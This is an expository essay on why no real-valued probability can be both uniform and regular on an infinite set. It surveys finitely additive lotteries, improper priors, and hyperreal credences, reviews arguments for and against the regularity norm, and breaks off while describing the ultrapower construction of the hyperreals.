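# Infinitesimal probabilities and the problem of uniform, regular priors on infinite sets

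## Why no real-valued probability is both uniform and regular on an infinite set

A fair lottery on the natural numbers has one ticket for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3, and so on. Exactly one ticket wins, and all tickets are equally likely to win. Number theorists use a similar idea when they ask how likely a "random integer" is to be even. But no assignment of real numbers gives every ticket the same positive probability, and standard probability theory does not allow every ticket to have probability 0 either. Some philosophers and mathematicians conclude that such a lottery makes no sense. Others change the theory, for example by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every natural number n.

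Storrs McCall and D. M. Armstrong called the example God's lottery in 1989 and made eternal salvation the prize. One of the choices they offered was between all the even-numbered tickets and all the multiples of three, a choice repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery*. The even numbers look like the better bet, but that preference needs some basis other than size in Georg Cantor's sense, because the members of the two sets can be paired one to one. Other writers call the example the de Finetti lottery, after the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who defended uniform probabilities on the integers. De Finetti himself seems to have written only of an integer chosen at random. According to *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of University of Pittsburgh course pages, later writers made the link with a lottery.

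### The terms

The sample space is the set of all possible outcomes, here the natural numbers. An event is a subset of the sample space. For example, "the winning number is even" is the event {2, 4, 6, ...}. A probability function P assigns each event a number of at least 0 and assigns the whole sample space the number 1.

Under finite additivity, the probability of a union of finitely many disjoint events (events with no outcome in common) is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to an infinite sequence of disjoint events, with the sum taken as an ordinary limit. Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms require probabilities to be real-valued and countably additive, but they do not require every subset of the sample space to have a probability. In *Uniform probability in cosmology*, Wenmackers (2023) reviews these axioms as the standard theory.

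A probability is uniform if all single outcomes have the same probability. For intervals of real numbers, uniformity means that intervals of equal length have equal probability. A probability is regular if only the impossible event, the empty set, has probability 0. A regular probability therefore gives every ticket in the lottery a positive chance.

"Probability" can refer to a chance, which is an objective feature of a process, such as a coin's tendency to land heads, or to a credence, which is a person's degree of belief. Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, pictures the concept as having an objective layer underneath and an epistemic layer on top. The proofs below hold for both chances and credences because they depend only on the arithmetic, but the right response to them may differ. Someone could accept that a ticket's chance of winning is 0 and still think that a rational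 person's credence in its winning should be positive.

### Three proofs

Suppose every ticket has the same real probability e, greater than 0. The real numbers have the Archimedean property, so some whole number n is large enough that n times e exceeds 1. By finite additivity, the probability that one of any n tickets wins is n times e, but no probability can exceed 1. If e is one in a million, a million and one tickets are enough to give the contradiction. The argument works on any infinite sample space, so no real-valued probability on such a space is both uniform and regular. In *Non-Archimedean Probability*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) run the argument in reverse, starting from a lottery that is fair and regular and proving that its probabilities must lie in a number system without the Archimedean property.

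That leaves 0 as the common value, which also fails under countable additivity. The whole sample space is the union of the single tickets, so its probability would be 0 + 0 + 0 + ..., which is 0, but it must be 1. Kolmogorov's theory therefore allows no uniform probability on the natural numbers, regular or not.

The second proof does not apply to larger sample spaces. The interval from 0 to 1 has a uniform probability, which gives every subinterval its length and every single point 0. In *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, Kerkvliet and Meester (2014) explain that countable additivity then forces every countable set of points to have probability 0, but the interval is uncountable (no infinite list contains all its points), so its uncountable subsets can have different probabilities. Every subset of the natural numbers is countable, so the same reasoning would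 force all of them to have probability 0.

On an uncountable space, unlike on a countable one, no real-valued probability is regular, whether or not it is uniform. For each positive integer n, fewer than n outcomes can have a probability above 1/n, because n such outcomes would together have a probability above 1. At most nine outcomes, for example, can have a probability above 1/10. Every outcome with positive probability has a probability above 1/n for some n, so it belongs to at least one of these finite sets. A sequence of finite sets contains only countably many outcomes, so the remaining outcomes, which are uncountably many, have probability 0.

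The argument assumes that every single outcome counts as an event. Pruss (2019) points out that people can describe only countably many events, and that any countable collection of events closed under complements and finite unions has a regular real-valued probability. It can be built by picking one point from each nonempty event in the collection and giving the picked points positive weights that add up to 1. The probability of an event is the total weight of the picked points inside it, which is positive for every nonempty event in the collection because each contains at least one. This makes the probability regular on the events people can describe, but it puts all the probability on countably many points chosen only to make the construction work, so it is not a reasonable model of a fair dart throw.

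A lottery on the natural numbers can easily be regular if it need not be uniform. Suppose ticket 1 has probability 1/2, ticket 2 has 1/4, ticket 3 has 1/8, and so on. The total is 1, countable additivity holds, and every nonempty set of tickets has positive probability. But ticket 1 is 512 times as likely to win as ticket 10, and the first ten tickets share 1,023/1,024 of the probability. Weights that decrease more slowly still favor the early tickets, since under countable additivity some finite initial block must hold at least 99 percent of the probability. Wenmackers cites an odd consequence that Kevin Kelly drew in 1996. If a general hypothesis is false, a person with such probabilities has to expect the first counterexample sooner rather than later, merely because the early numbers carry more weight.

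### Vitali's sets

Uniform measures on the real line face a further limit, unrelated to regularity. In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali showed that no measure of the usual kind gives a length to every set of real numbers. Take the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and put two of them in the same class when their difference is rational. Choose one number from each class, and let V be the set of chosen numbers. Then shift V by every rational number in the interval, subtracting 1 from any result that is 1 or more. The shifted copies are countably many, do not overlap, and together fill the interval. If V has a length, every copy has the same length, so the lengths add up to 0 or infinity, not 1. The second proof uses the same argument, with tickets in place of copies of V. The argument here assumes real values, countable additivity, lengths that do not change under shifts, and the axiom of choice,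 which allows infinitely many choices without a rule for making them. The usual response is to keep all four assumptions and deny that V has a length, so V is not an event. In 1923 Stefan Banach proved that every subset of the line can have a length if only finite additivity is required, and in 1964 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory, without the full axiom of choice, in which all sets of real numbers have ordinary lengths.

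### Giving up uniformity or regularity

One can escape the three proofs by dropping any of several assumptions. The most conservative option is to give up uniformity on the natural numbers, and with it the fair lottery. This keeps real values, countable additivity and, if one wants it, regularity. The physicist Edwin Jaynes and the cosmologist Alan Guth accept giving up the fair lottery, and Wenmackers counts both among those who reject the idea of such a lottery. *Fair Infinite Lotteries* (Wenmackers and Horsten 2010) treats fairness as non-negotiable, on the grounds that an unfair lottery is a different subject. Giving up uniformity also does nothing for uncountable spaces, where the third proof rules out regularity without assuming uniformity.

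The standard theory gives up regularity on the interval. This allows a uniform, countably additive measure, and with it most of modern analysis, but probability 0 no longer means impossible. As Benci and colleagues observe, each point then has probability 0 of being the one the dart hits, although the dart is certain to hit some point. One can read 0 as "very unlikely" and 1 as "almost surely", but then the connection between the formulas and what they describe becomes vague. On the natural numbers, the second proof shows that a uniform probability must give up countable additivity as well.

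### De Finetti's finitely additive lottery

De Finetti required only finite additivity. In a fair lottery on the integers, every ticket can then have probability 0, as does every finite set of tickets, while the whole set has probability 1. This is consistent because finite additivity doesn't constrain infinite sums. De Finetti thought that probability theory should not forbid someone to regard all the integers as equally likely. He also found countable additivity an arbitrary place to stop. He argued that if adding up infinitely many probabilities is legitimate, it ought to be legitimate for uncountable collections too. But real-valued probabilities can't always be added that way. Under a uniform distribution on an interval, each point has probability 0 and the whole interval has probability 1. Kolmogorov himself wrote that he adopted the axiom of countable additivity "arbitrarily", since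 it had proved expedient in research.

The usual example of such a probability is asymptotic density, which comes from number theory. The asymptotic density of a set A of natural numbers is the limit, as n grows, of the fraction of the numbers from 1 to n that belong to A, if that limit exists. The even numbers have density 1/2 and the multiples of four have density 1/4. Any set containing just one number has density 0, and so does the infinite set of all primes.

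Some sets have no density. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the numbers with an odd number of digits. They make up about a tenth of the numbers up to 100, about nine tenths of those up to 1,000, and about a tenth of those up to 10,000, and the fraction keeps oscillating. Two sets can also each have a density while their intersection has none. The numbers n for which n plus its number of digits is even have density 1/2, and so do the odd numbers, but their intersection is the set of odd numbers with an odd number of digits, which has no density. Mathematicians can extend density to a finitely additive probability on all subsets by using a generalized limit, which assigns a value even to sequences that oscillate. There are many such extensions, and they differ on exactly the sets that have no density. Kerkvliet and Meester note that proving any extension exists also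 requires some form of the axiom of choice.

It is also not obvious that density is the right notion of uniformity. Lei and Kadane (2018), in *On the probability that two random integers are coprime*, distinguish three notions. The strictest requires a probability to agree with density wherever density exists. A weaker one requires only that shifting a set by one leaves its probability unchanged. The weakest requires only that, for each k, each of the k possible remainders on division by k has probability 1/k. The standard textbook result is that two random integers have no common factor above 1 with probability 6/π², about 0.61. Lei and Kadane prove that, when the three notions are extended to pairs of integers, the strictest gives this value, while the other two allow any value from 0 to 6/π². Kerkvliet and Meester strengthen the strictest notion by generalizing a property of uniform measures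 on finite spaces, that conditioning on a subset leaves a uniform measure on that subset. Their condition determines the probability of some sets without a density, and their method gives probability 1/2 to the set of numbers with an odd number of digits.

All three notions also depend on the order of the numbers. If the integers are listed with two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ...), the fraction of even numbers tends to 1/3. In a finite lottery, swapping the numbers on the tickets changes nothing. Pruss (2022) shows that probabilities in an infinite lottery can stay the same under every relabeling of the tickets only if any infinite set whose complement is also infinite has no probability assigned to it at all. If the even numbers had probability p, so would the odd numbers, the multiples of four, and the even numbers that are not multiples of four, because some relabeling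 turns the even numbers into each of these sets. The last two sets together make up the even numbers, so p = 2p and p is 0. But the even and odd numbers together make up everything, so 2p is 1. The philosopher John Norton draws a more radical conclusion, which Wenmackers discusses at length. He keeps the invariance, abandons probability for such lotteries, and rates all these sets alike, "as likely as not". On his scale the even numbers are no more likely than the multiples of a million. Wenmackers and Horsten would rather give up the invariance, and that seems the smaller loss, at least where the tickets have an order.

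Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, accepts de Finetti's lottery but not his general view of additivity. Bartha thinks the lottery is a real exception to countable additivity and shows that this axiom is less fundamental than the others, but that such exceptions can be identified and isolated, so the axiom can be kept elsewhere. Doing without it can cause serious problems. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, cites a result by Lester Dubins and calls it strongly paradoxical.

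### Improper priors

One can also keep countable additivity and drop the requirement that the total be 1. If every ticket has weight 1, a set of ten tickets has weight 10, and every infinite set has infinite weight. This measure is uniform, gives no ticket weight 0, and doesn't change when the tickets are relabeled. Bayesian statisticians call such a measure an improper prior when they use it to represent belief before seeing the evidence. Their usual example is a constant density over the whole real line, where, as on the natural numbers, a uniform probability is impossible.

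These weights are not probabilities, and they cannot be turned into probabilities by dividing by the total when the total is infinite. The even numbers and the multiples of four have the same infinite weight, so the weights do not determine which is likelier. Conditioning on something of finite weight does give probabilities. If a reliable witness reports that the winning ticket is one of ten named tickets, each of the ten has probability 1/10. If the witness reports only that the number is even, the remaining weight is still infinite and gives no probabilities. Statisticians rely on the first kind of case. After one measurement with a normally distributed error, the constant density on the line becomes a bell curve around the measured value, with total 1. In 1955 Alfréd Rényi built an axiomatic theory on this idea, taking conditional probabilities as basic, and Wenmackers suggests that it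 could make rigorous what some physicists already do with infinite measures in cosmology.

### More numbers

The remaining option is to enlarge the set of values to include infinitesimals. If each ticket has an infinitesimal probability e, no finite number of tickets has a total probability above 1, so the first proof fails. The third also fails, because an infinitesimal never exceeds 1/n and the finite collections in that proof no longer include every outcome with positive probability. Uniformity, regularity and finite additivity can then hold together, with a probability for every set of tickets. Ordinary countable additivity fails, because adding tickets one at a time gives e, 2e, 3e and so on, which are all infinitesimal and do not approach 1. It has to be replaced by a different rule for infinite sums. The probabilities are also not unique, and they are not invariant under relabeling,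 since Pruss's argument uses nothing about the real numbers beyond simple arithmetic.

In a lottery with n tickets, each ticket has probability 1/n, and these probabilities sum to 1 however large n is. De Finetti's theory lets n go to infinity before adding, so each probability becomes 0 and the information about how fast 1/n shrank is lost. Wenmackers argues that infinitesimal probabilities keep this information and can therefore sum to 1. According to Wenmackers, de Finetti considered infinitesimal probabilities in 1936 but chose to keep the real numbers and give up countable additivity.

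## Must rational credence be regular?

Infinitesimal probabilities make regularity possible on infinite sample spaces, but that counts in their favor only if there is some reason to want regularity. Many philosophers think rational credences must be regular, meaning that a rational person never gives credence 0 to something that might be true. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, reconstructs four arguments for this norm and rejects all of them.

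### Which possibilities count

In Easwaran's formulation, a rational person has credence 0 in a proposition only if it is doxastically impossible for her, meaning that she is certain it is false. Equivalently, she has credence 1 only in what she is certain of. The sample space contains every possibility she has not ruled out, and a proposition is the event consisting of the possibilities in which it is true. Some of these possibilities may be impossible in another sense. For example, many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything but H2O, but someone who knows no chemistry may not have ruled out that it is something else.

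Tang (2012), in *Regularity Reformulated*, compares versions of regularity that use other kinds of possibility. For Abner Shimony, John Kemeny and Rudolf Carnap, only a logical truth may have credence 1. David Lewis reserved credence 0 for propositions true in no possible world, which makes the relevant possibility metaphysical. Both versions are so strict that a person could not rationally be certain that she exists, and an omniscient god could not rationally be certain of everyday facts, because these truths are neither logically nor metaphysically necessary. Yet the metaphysical version is oddly lenient in permitting credence 1 that water is H2O, which chemists had to discover by experiment.

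Robert Stalnaker's version of the norm depends on what the person knows, and the doxastic version depends on what she believes or is certain of. Both versions avoid the problem about one's own existence, but they can permit too much. Tang's example is the proposition that no asteroid collided with Earth in 400 BCE. If knowing this is enough to permit credence 1, the norm no longer requires much open-mindedness. If "doxastically possible" just means "has a credence above 0", nobody can violate the norm.

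Easwaran avoids this last problem by distinguishing certainty from credence 1. The sample space represents what a person has ruled out, and the probability function represents her credences. She can then have credence 1 that a dart will miss the exact center of the board without being certain that it will. Regularity forbids this combination, so the norm is not trivial. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, adds that a person can fall short of regularity by having no credence, not even 0, in something she regards as possible. In the standard theory, for example, the dart might land in Vitali's set, but that set has no probability.

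### From strict coherence to hyperreal numbers

The idea that anything possible is more probable than the impossible is older than the norm that credences should be regular. According to Wenmackers, de Finetti made it a postulate in 1931, in a theory that ranks events by probability without assigning them numbers. He noticed that such a ranking is in general non-Archimedean, and that real numbers can represent it only by neglecting infinitely small probabilities.

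The norm came out of work on betting. Ramsey and de Finetti had argued that rational credences must be coherent. A person is incoherent if she would accept each bet in a set that together guarantees her a loss (a Dutch book). In 1955 Shimony proposed the stronger condition that a rational person should also refuse any set of bets that might lose and cannot win. Carnap later named this strict coherence. Shimony argued that strictly coherent credences must be regular, Kemeny argued in the same year that regular credences are strictly coherent, and Carnap concluded from the two results that the conditions are equivalent. Stalnaker gave a version of the argument in 1970. *Strict coherence on many-valued events* (Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna 2018) extends the equivalence to logics in which a proposition can be partly true.

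Shimony defined strict coherence only for finite sets of beliefs. He remarked that on an infinite set the right betting odds would have to be infinitesimal, which he thought impossible because the positive real numbers are Archimedean. In notes written in 1960 but not published until 1980, Carnap tried to design a number system with infinitely small credences. By the time the notes appeared, Abraham Robinson had developed the hyperreal numbers, and in 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg had used them to give a positive infinitesimal probability to each point that a dart might hit. In 1980 Brian Skyrms, in a short appendix, and Lewis, in two paragraphs, proposed hyperreal credences to save regularity. Easwaran reports that philosophers in the area generally accepted the proposal for the next several decades.

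The proposal concerns propositions that Easwaran calls minuscule, whose probability is below 1/n for every natural number n. Their probability may be either 0 or infinitesimal. Suppose a dart lands on a square board and is equally likely to land in any two regions of the same area. For every n, the vertical line through the middle of the board lies inside a strip 1/n as wide as the board, and the dart lands in that strip with probability 1/n. The proposition that the dart hits the line is therefore minuscule, though it could be true. Easwaran also gives a more realistic example, the proposition that a physical constant has exactly a certain value.

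### Learning something that had credence 0

Two of the arguments concern learning. On the usual Bayesian view, a person who learns B should replace her credence in each proposition A with P(A | B), her earlier credence in A given B. This is called conditioning. Lewis wanted it to make sense for anything a person might learn. His argument has four premises:

1. A person can learn any proposition that is doxastically possible for her.
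2. When she learns B, her new credence in A is P(A | B).
3. P(A | B) is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B, so it is undefined when B has probability 0.
4. Learning something cannot leave a rational person without any credences.

If a person had credence 0 in a possible proposition, she could learn that proposition, and conditioning on it would leave her with no credences. So a rational person gives every possible proposition a credence above 0. Richard Jeffrey's rule, which doesn't require her to become certain of her evidence, doesn't avoid the problem, because it uses the same conditional credences.

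Easwaran rejects the ratio definition. Suppose someone learns that the dart has hit the vertical line in the middle of the board. It seems natural for her to have credence 1/2 that it hit the upper half of the line, but the ratio is 0/0. Hájek (2003) argues that the ratio is an inadequate analysis and that conditional probability is the more fundamental notion. Karl Popper's axioms, like Rényi's, take conditional probabilities as basic and allow conditions with probability 0. Kolmogorov himself gave a different account of such cases later in the book that contains the ratio definition. On all these accounts, P(A | B) times P(B) still equals the probability of "A and B". When B has probability 0, this equation reduces to 0 = 0, so it allows P(A | B) to be any number from 0 to 1.

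A defender of regularity can answer that Popper's conditional probabilities are infinitesimal probabilities in another form, since Vann McGee showed that one can always obtain them from hyperreal probabilities by taking standard parts. But many different hyperreal assignments give the same conditional probabilities, and Easwaran sees no reason to think the extra detail corresponds to anything in a person's beliefs. Lewis's argument does show that there must be some coherent way to respond to any evidence one regards as possible, but basic conditional credences provide one without regularity.

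### Stubbornness

Lewis's other argument about learning concerns the proposition that the evidence is supposed to support. If that proposition, A, has credence 0, then so does "A and B" for any B. By the ratio definition, the credence in A after learning B is then 0 or undefined, so no evidence can make it high. But for any proposition that a reasonable person regards as possible, some evidence would give her a high credence in it. So a reasonable person does not start with credence 0 in such a proposition. Someone who did, Lewis wrote, "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

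Easwaran again rejects the ratio definition. Before the throw, a person has credence 0 that the dart will hit the upper half of the middle line. When she learns that it has hit the line, her credence rises to 1/2. She also had credence 0 in this evidence before the throw, and on the alternative accounts such evidence can raise a credence from 0 to any value.

One could object that nobody ever learns anything so precise, since all measurements have some error. Easwaran replies that if people can learn propositions with credence 0, the ratio definition fails and credences can rise from 0. If they can't, he sees nothing unreasonable in never coming to believe such propositions.

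His second reply is that infinitesimals don't remove the difficulty. Suppose a person has a positive infinitesimal credence e in A and learns B, which had credence 1/1,000. Her credence in "A and B" was at most e, so her new credence in A is at most 1,000e, which is still infinitesimal. The same is true for any other positive real number in place of 1/1,000. To raise A to a noticeable credence, she has to learn something that was itself infinitesimally probable. For example, if A entails B and B had credence 2e, learning B raises A to 1/2. In Easwaran's general version of the argument, if A has minuscule credence, only evidence that had minuscule credence can raise it to a high one, whether "minuscule" means 0 or infinitesimal. Avoiding this conclusion requires giving up conditioning or a basic law of probability, and either would also destroy Lewis's argument.

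This removes stubbornness as a reason to prefer infinitesimals to 0, but the first horn of the dilemma does not settle every case, and the second seems too quick. A scientist may never learn directly that an exact law holds and still want her measurements to support it. For example, she might test the law that electric force varies inversely with distance raised to the power of exactly 2. If she spreads her credence evenly over exponents from 1 to 3, and then learns that the true value lies in an interval of width 0.001 around 2, her credence in exactly 2 is at most infinitesimal both before and after the measurement. For the measurement to give the law substantial support, she needed to start with a positive real credence in that value. If she had given it 1/10 and spread the other 9/10 evenly, the same measurement would have raised her credence in exactly 2 to more than 99 percent.

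The statistician Dennis Lindley gave similar advice under the name Cromwell's rule. He wanted people to assign a small probability, perhaps one in a million, to the moon being made of green cheese, so that they could change their minds if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese. An infinitesimal credence would not allow this unless the astronauts' return with cheese had also been infinitesimally probable beforehand. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that the cases that arise in science do not need infinitesimals, because a suitable real-valued probability can preserve "enough" regularity for them.

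### A bet that can lose and cannot win

The betting argument, which Easwaran takes from Skyrms, begins with the price of a bet that pays its buyer $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise.

1. A rational person regards the bet as fair, to buy or to sell, when its price in dollars equals her credence in A. She regards a lower price as favorable for buying and a higher price as favorable for selling.
2. No rational person regards a bet as fair or favorable if she might lose and cannot win.
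3. If she sells the bet for $0, she loses $1 if A is true and gains nothing otherwise.

If a person's credence in A is 0, she has to regard $0 as a fair price for selling a bet that pays out if A is true. But if A is possible for her, she must not regard that price as fair. So a rational person never has credence 0 in a proposition that is possible for her.

To Easwaran, a bet that might lose and cannot win seems bad, so he is unwilling to reply that only a guaranteed loss is irrational. He instead weakens the assumption about prices. A rational person still regards prices below her credence as favorable for buying and prices above it as favorable for selling, but the assumption no longer covers a price exactly equal to her credence. Someone with credence 0 in A is then happy to sell the bet for any positive amount, but may refuse to sell it for nothing. The argument now proves only that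 credences are never negative, which the probability axioms already require.

The ordinary Dutch book argument survives this change. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't. At prices she regards as fair, she pays $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1. Under the weaker assumption, a bookmaker can lower each price by a cent so that she regards both bets as strictly favorable. She then pays $1.08 and still loses 8 cents whatever happens. The same method works whenever finitely many bets guarantee a loss, because the discounts can be made small enough to preserve the loss. The bet against regularity can't be adjusted this way, because if its price rises by even a fraction of a cent, the seller has something to gain.

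Easwaran thinks the weaker assumption also helps those who want countable additivity and no more. With fair prices, one can make a Dutch book against any failure of additivity, including failures over uncountably many events, which would rule out the uniform distribution on an interval. With strictly favorable prices, the argument still works for a countable sequence of bets, because the discounts can be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of some small amount, which keeps their total small. It fails for uncountably many bets, because each bet the person sells must bring in a positive amount, and uncountably many positive amounts always have an infinite sum. De Finetti had complained that stopping at countable additivity was arbitrary, and this gives a reason to stop there.

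A defender of regularity cannot insist that every bet has an exactly fair price if prices are in money. When A has an infinitesimal credence, no real price for a bet on A is fair, because every positive real price is favorable for selling and a price of 0 is favorable for buying. Assuming that every bet has an exactly fair price therefore requires infinitesimal prices as well as infinitesimal credences. Easwaran prefers to break ties by something other than expected value. When A has credence 0, buying and selling a bet on A for nothing both have expected value 0, but the buyer can only win and the seller can only lose.

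Tang has a different objection, which applies even if one accepts Shimony's assumptions about betting. A person exists only contingently, but she cannot lose a bet that she exists, so credence 1 in her own existence exposes her to no possible loss. The betting argument therefore supports at most a narrower norm, which forbids credence 1 in a proposition only when it is possible to have that credence and be wrong. Tang defends a norm of this kind, where "possible" means that one cannot rule it out a priori. This norm still forbids credence 1 that the dart will miss a given point. Tang suggests that the norm should perhaps concern certainty instead of credence 1, if Bayesians can represent the difference. Easwaran's use of the sample space is one way to represent it.

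### What credence 0 means

Easwaran suspects that most defenders of regularity have a simpler reason. Credence 0 is the lowest there is, so it ought to belong only to what one has ruled out. If a person has credence 0 both in a contradiction and in the dart's hitting the center, her credences seem to describe her as equally confident in the two, which she is not. As a formal argument:

1. Anything doxastically possible is more likely, for a person, than a contradiction.
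2. If p is more likely than q for a rational person, her credence in p is greater than her credence in q.
3. A contradiction has credence 0.

It follows that everything possible has positive credence. Easwaran accepts that the dart's hitting the center is more likely than a contradiction, but he denies that every such difference must appear in the numbers, an assumption he calls the numerical fallacy. A Bayesian description of a person contains a set of possibilities and conditional credences as well as unconditional ones, and any of these might help determine which of two propositions is more likely.

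He suggests two ways to do this. One is to count p as more likely than q if p has the greater credence, or if q is a proper subset of p (p contains every possibility in q and at least one more). A contradiction is the empty set, which is a proper subset of every other set, so anything possible is more likely than a contradiction. The other is to compare the credences of p and q given that at least one of them is true. In the fair lottery, given that either ticket 7 wins or a contradiction is true, the credence that ticket 7 wins is 1 and the credence in the contradiction is 0.

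### Comparative regularity

Comparative regularity is the view that one should always be more confident in a possible event than in an impossible one. It is compatible with real-valued credences. DiBella (2022), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, argues for a weak form of it that doesn't mention numbers. DiBella calls a proposition A epistemically possible if it is not the case that one should be certain of not-A. Suppose, for contradiction, that one should be at least as confident in the empty event as in such an A. Adding an event disjoint from both sides of a comparison should not change it, so we can add not-A to each side. It follows that one should be at least as confident in not-A as in the whole sample space. But one should be certain of the whole sample space, and therefore of not-A, which contradicts the assumption that A is possible.

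The conclusion is only that rationality never requires a person to be as confident in something impossible as in something possible. It leaves open whether rationality sometimes permits this. It also doesn't imply that possible events have positive credences, unless one adds that numerical credences must reproduce every comparison of confidence. Timothy Williamson and Matthew Parker, among others, reject even comparative regularity.

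Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, examines attempts by de Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran to combine comparative regularity with real-valued credences. Thong considers three rules, each of which is meant to give the exact conditions under which a person is less confident in A than in B:

| Rule | A ranks below B exactly when |
|---|---|
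| Proper containment | A has the lower credence, or A is a proper subset of B |
| Conditionality | A has the lower credence, given that A or B is true |
| Symmetric difference | "A but not B" has a lower credence than "B but not A", given that exactly one of A and B is true |

All three rank every possible event above the impossible one, but conditionality can fail to rank an event below another that includes an extra possibility. Let A be the event that the dart misses the center, and let B be the event that it lands anywhere on the board. Given that A or B is true, both have credence 1, so conditionality does not rank A below B, even though B also includes the center. The symmetric difference rule sets aside what A and B have in common and compares only the rest. Since that leaves the center for B and nothing for A, the rule ranks B above A.

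### Thong's counterexample

Thong's counterexample affects all three rules. Suppose a point is chosen from the interval from 0 to 1 in a fair lottery, so that closed intervals of equal length are equally likely. Let A be the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 without the endpoint 0.2, and let B be the interval from 0.8 to 0.9 with both endpoints. The point 0.2 could be chosen, so by comparative regularity it is more likely than an impossible event. Adding it to A therefore gives a more likely interval. That interval is closed and has the same length as B, so it is exactly as likely as B, and A is less likely than B.

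None of the rules gives this result. A and B both have credence 0.1, and neither is a subset of the other. Given that the point lies in one of them, each has credence 1/2. They do not overlap, so the symmetric difference rule makes the same comparison and also gives a tie. The example's assumptions are consistent, since DiBella constructed a ranking that satisfies all of them.

Thong doesn't regard the example as a decisive argument against real-valued credences. Each rule can still serve as a sufficient condition. For instance, if A has the lower credence given that A or B is true, then A is less likely. This still ranks everything possible above the impossible, but it doesn't compare the two intervals, so it no longer determines the whole ranking. Thong also concludes that Easwaran's reply to the argument about the meaning of 0 fails, because both of Easwaran's replacements for its second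 premise are false. That seems too strong. Someone can deny that every difference in confidence appears in the numbers without having a formula for the differences that don't.

Easwaran could also deny that the two closed intervals are equally likely. In discussing a different example, he says that people cannot reliably tell whether two events are equally likely or incomparable, with neither more likely than the other. If the closed intervals are incomparable, nothing follows about A and B. But this reply faces a problem, illustrated by an example from Pruss (2025), *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities*. Suppose heads and tails are equally likely, and let E be the event that an independent dart hits the exact center of its target. "Heads or E" contains more possibilities than heads alone, so it is more likely than heads. It should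 then be more likely than tails too, but the rules do not rank it above tails. Avoiding the contradiction requires denying that heads and tails are equally likely, which means that there are no fair coins.

Thong left open whether some fourth rule could do better. Pruss proves that none can if the ranking must be complete (any two events can be compared), obey the usual laws, and depend only on conditional probabilities and relations between sets. Allowing incomparable events does not help with a fair spinner that stops at a random point on a circle, at least if we want the two halves of the circle to be equally likely.

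The proof starts with conditional probabilities that do not change when events are rotated. The circle is split into two halves, A and B, each containing one of its two endpoints. Pruss finds a rearrangement of the points that leaves all the conditional probabilities unchanged but turns A into B without its endpoint, and B into A with both endpoints. If B were at most as likely as A, a rule that uses only conditional probabilities and set relations would have to rank the rearranged sets the same way, so A with both endpoints would be at most as likely as B with none. But adding an endpoint to A makes it more likely, and removing one from B makes it less likely, so A with both endpoints must be more likely than B with none. The same argument works with A and B exchanged, so the rule cannot make them equally likely.

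In *Not staying regular?*, Thong (2025) describes two rankings of the events in a lottery on the natural numbers and argues that a rational person could plausibly have either. If so, three claims cannot all be true: that credences are real-valued, that set relations and credences settle every comparison, and that a higher conditional credence always means greater confidence.

Someone who accepts that A is less likely than B in Thong's example can keep real-valued credences by treating the ranking as a further basic fact about a person's beliefs. Pruss thinks de Finetti may have had this combination in mind, but finds it inelegant. With infinitesimals, the credences themselves can reflect the ranking. If the point 0.2 has a positive infinitesimal credence and the two closed intervals have equal credences, A's credence is smaller than B's by exactly that infinitesimal.

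## Number systems that contain infinitesimals

Leibniz based his version of calculus on infinitely small quantities, but neither he nor his followers could state exactly what rules such quantities obey. By the 1870s mathematicians had rebuilt calculus on limits of real numbers. Wenmackers recounts that this strengthened the general belief that infinitesimals could not meet modern standards of rigor. Robinson disproved this belief in 1960 by constructing the hyperreal numbers.

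### Ordered fields

An ordered field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except 0, under the usual laws of arithmetic. It also has an ordering in which adding the same number to both sides of an inequality preserves it, and the product of two positive numbers is positive. The rational numbers and the real numbers are ordered fields.

An ordered field is Archimedean if, for every positive x, some natural number n makes nx greater than 1. If no n does this for some positive x, then x is at most 1/n for every n, so x is an infinitesimal. The non-Archimedean ordered fields are therefore exactly the ones that contain infinitesimals. They also contain infinite numbers, because dividing 1 by a positive infinitesimal gives a number greater than every natural number.

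Any ordered field that contains all the real numbers and at least one other number x contains infinitesimals. Cutland (1983) gives a short proof in *Nonstandard Measure Theory and Its Applications*. If x is infinite, 1/x is infinitesimal. If x is finite, let r be the least upper bound of the real numbers below x. Since x is not real, it differs from r, but only by an infinitesimal. The number r is the standard part of x. For example, if e is an infinitesimal, the standard part of 3 + e is 3 and that of e is 0.

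The simplest example is the field generated by a single positive infinitesimal e. Its members are fractions whose numerator and denominator are polynomials in e, such as (2 + e)/(1 − 3e²). A polynomial in e is positive if the coefficient of its lowest power is positive. For example, e − 1,000e² is positive because e² is infinitely smaller than e.

Even this small field is enough for a fair lottery if the only events are finite sets of tickets and their complements, called cofinite sets. Every set of n tickets gets probability ne, and its complement gets 1 − ne. This rule is uniform, and Mancosu and Massas (2023) prove in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory* that it is also regular and finitely additive on an infinite sample space of any size. But "the winning number is even" is not one of its events, since the even numbers are neither finite nor cofinite. Giving every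 set of tickets a probability requires more numbers and a way to count infinite sets.

### Building the hyperreals from sequences

The usual construction of the hyperreals, called the ultrapower, starts with infinite sequences of real numbers. Sequences are added and multiplied term by term, and the constant sequence 5, 5, 5, ... stands for the real number 5. The sequences do not yet form a field, because multiplying 1, 0, 1, 0, ... by 0, 1, 0, 1, ... gives 0, 0, 0, 0, ..., although neither factor is 0. Comparing terms also fails to order these two factors, since neither is consistently larger.

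To fix this, mathematicians choose a collection of sets of natural numbers and call its members large. The collection has to meet these conditions:

1. The set of all natural numbers is large, and the empty set is not.
2. Any set that contains a large set is large.
3. The intersection of two large sets is large.
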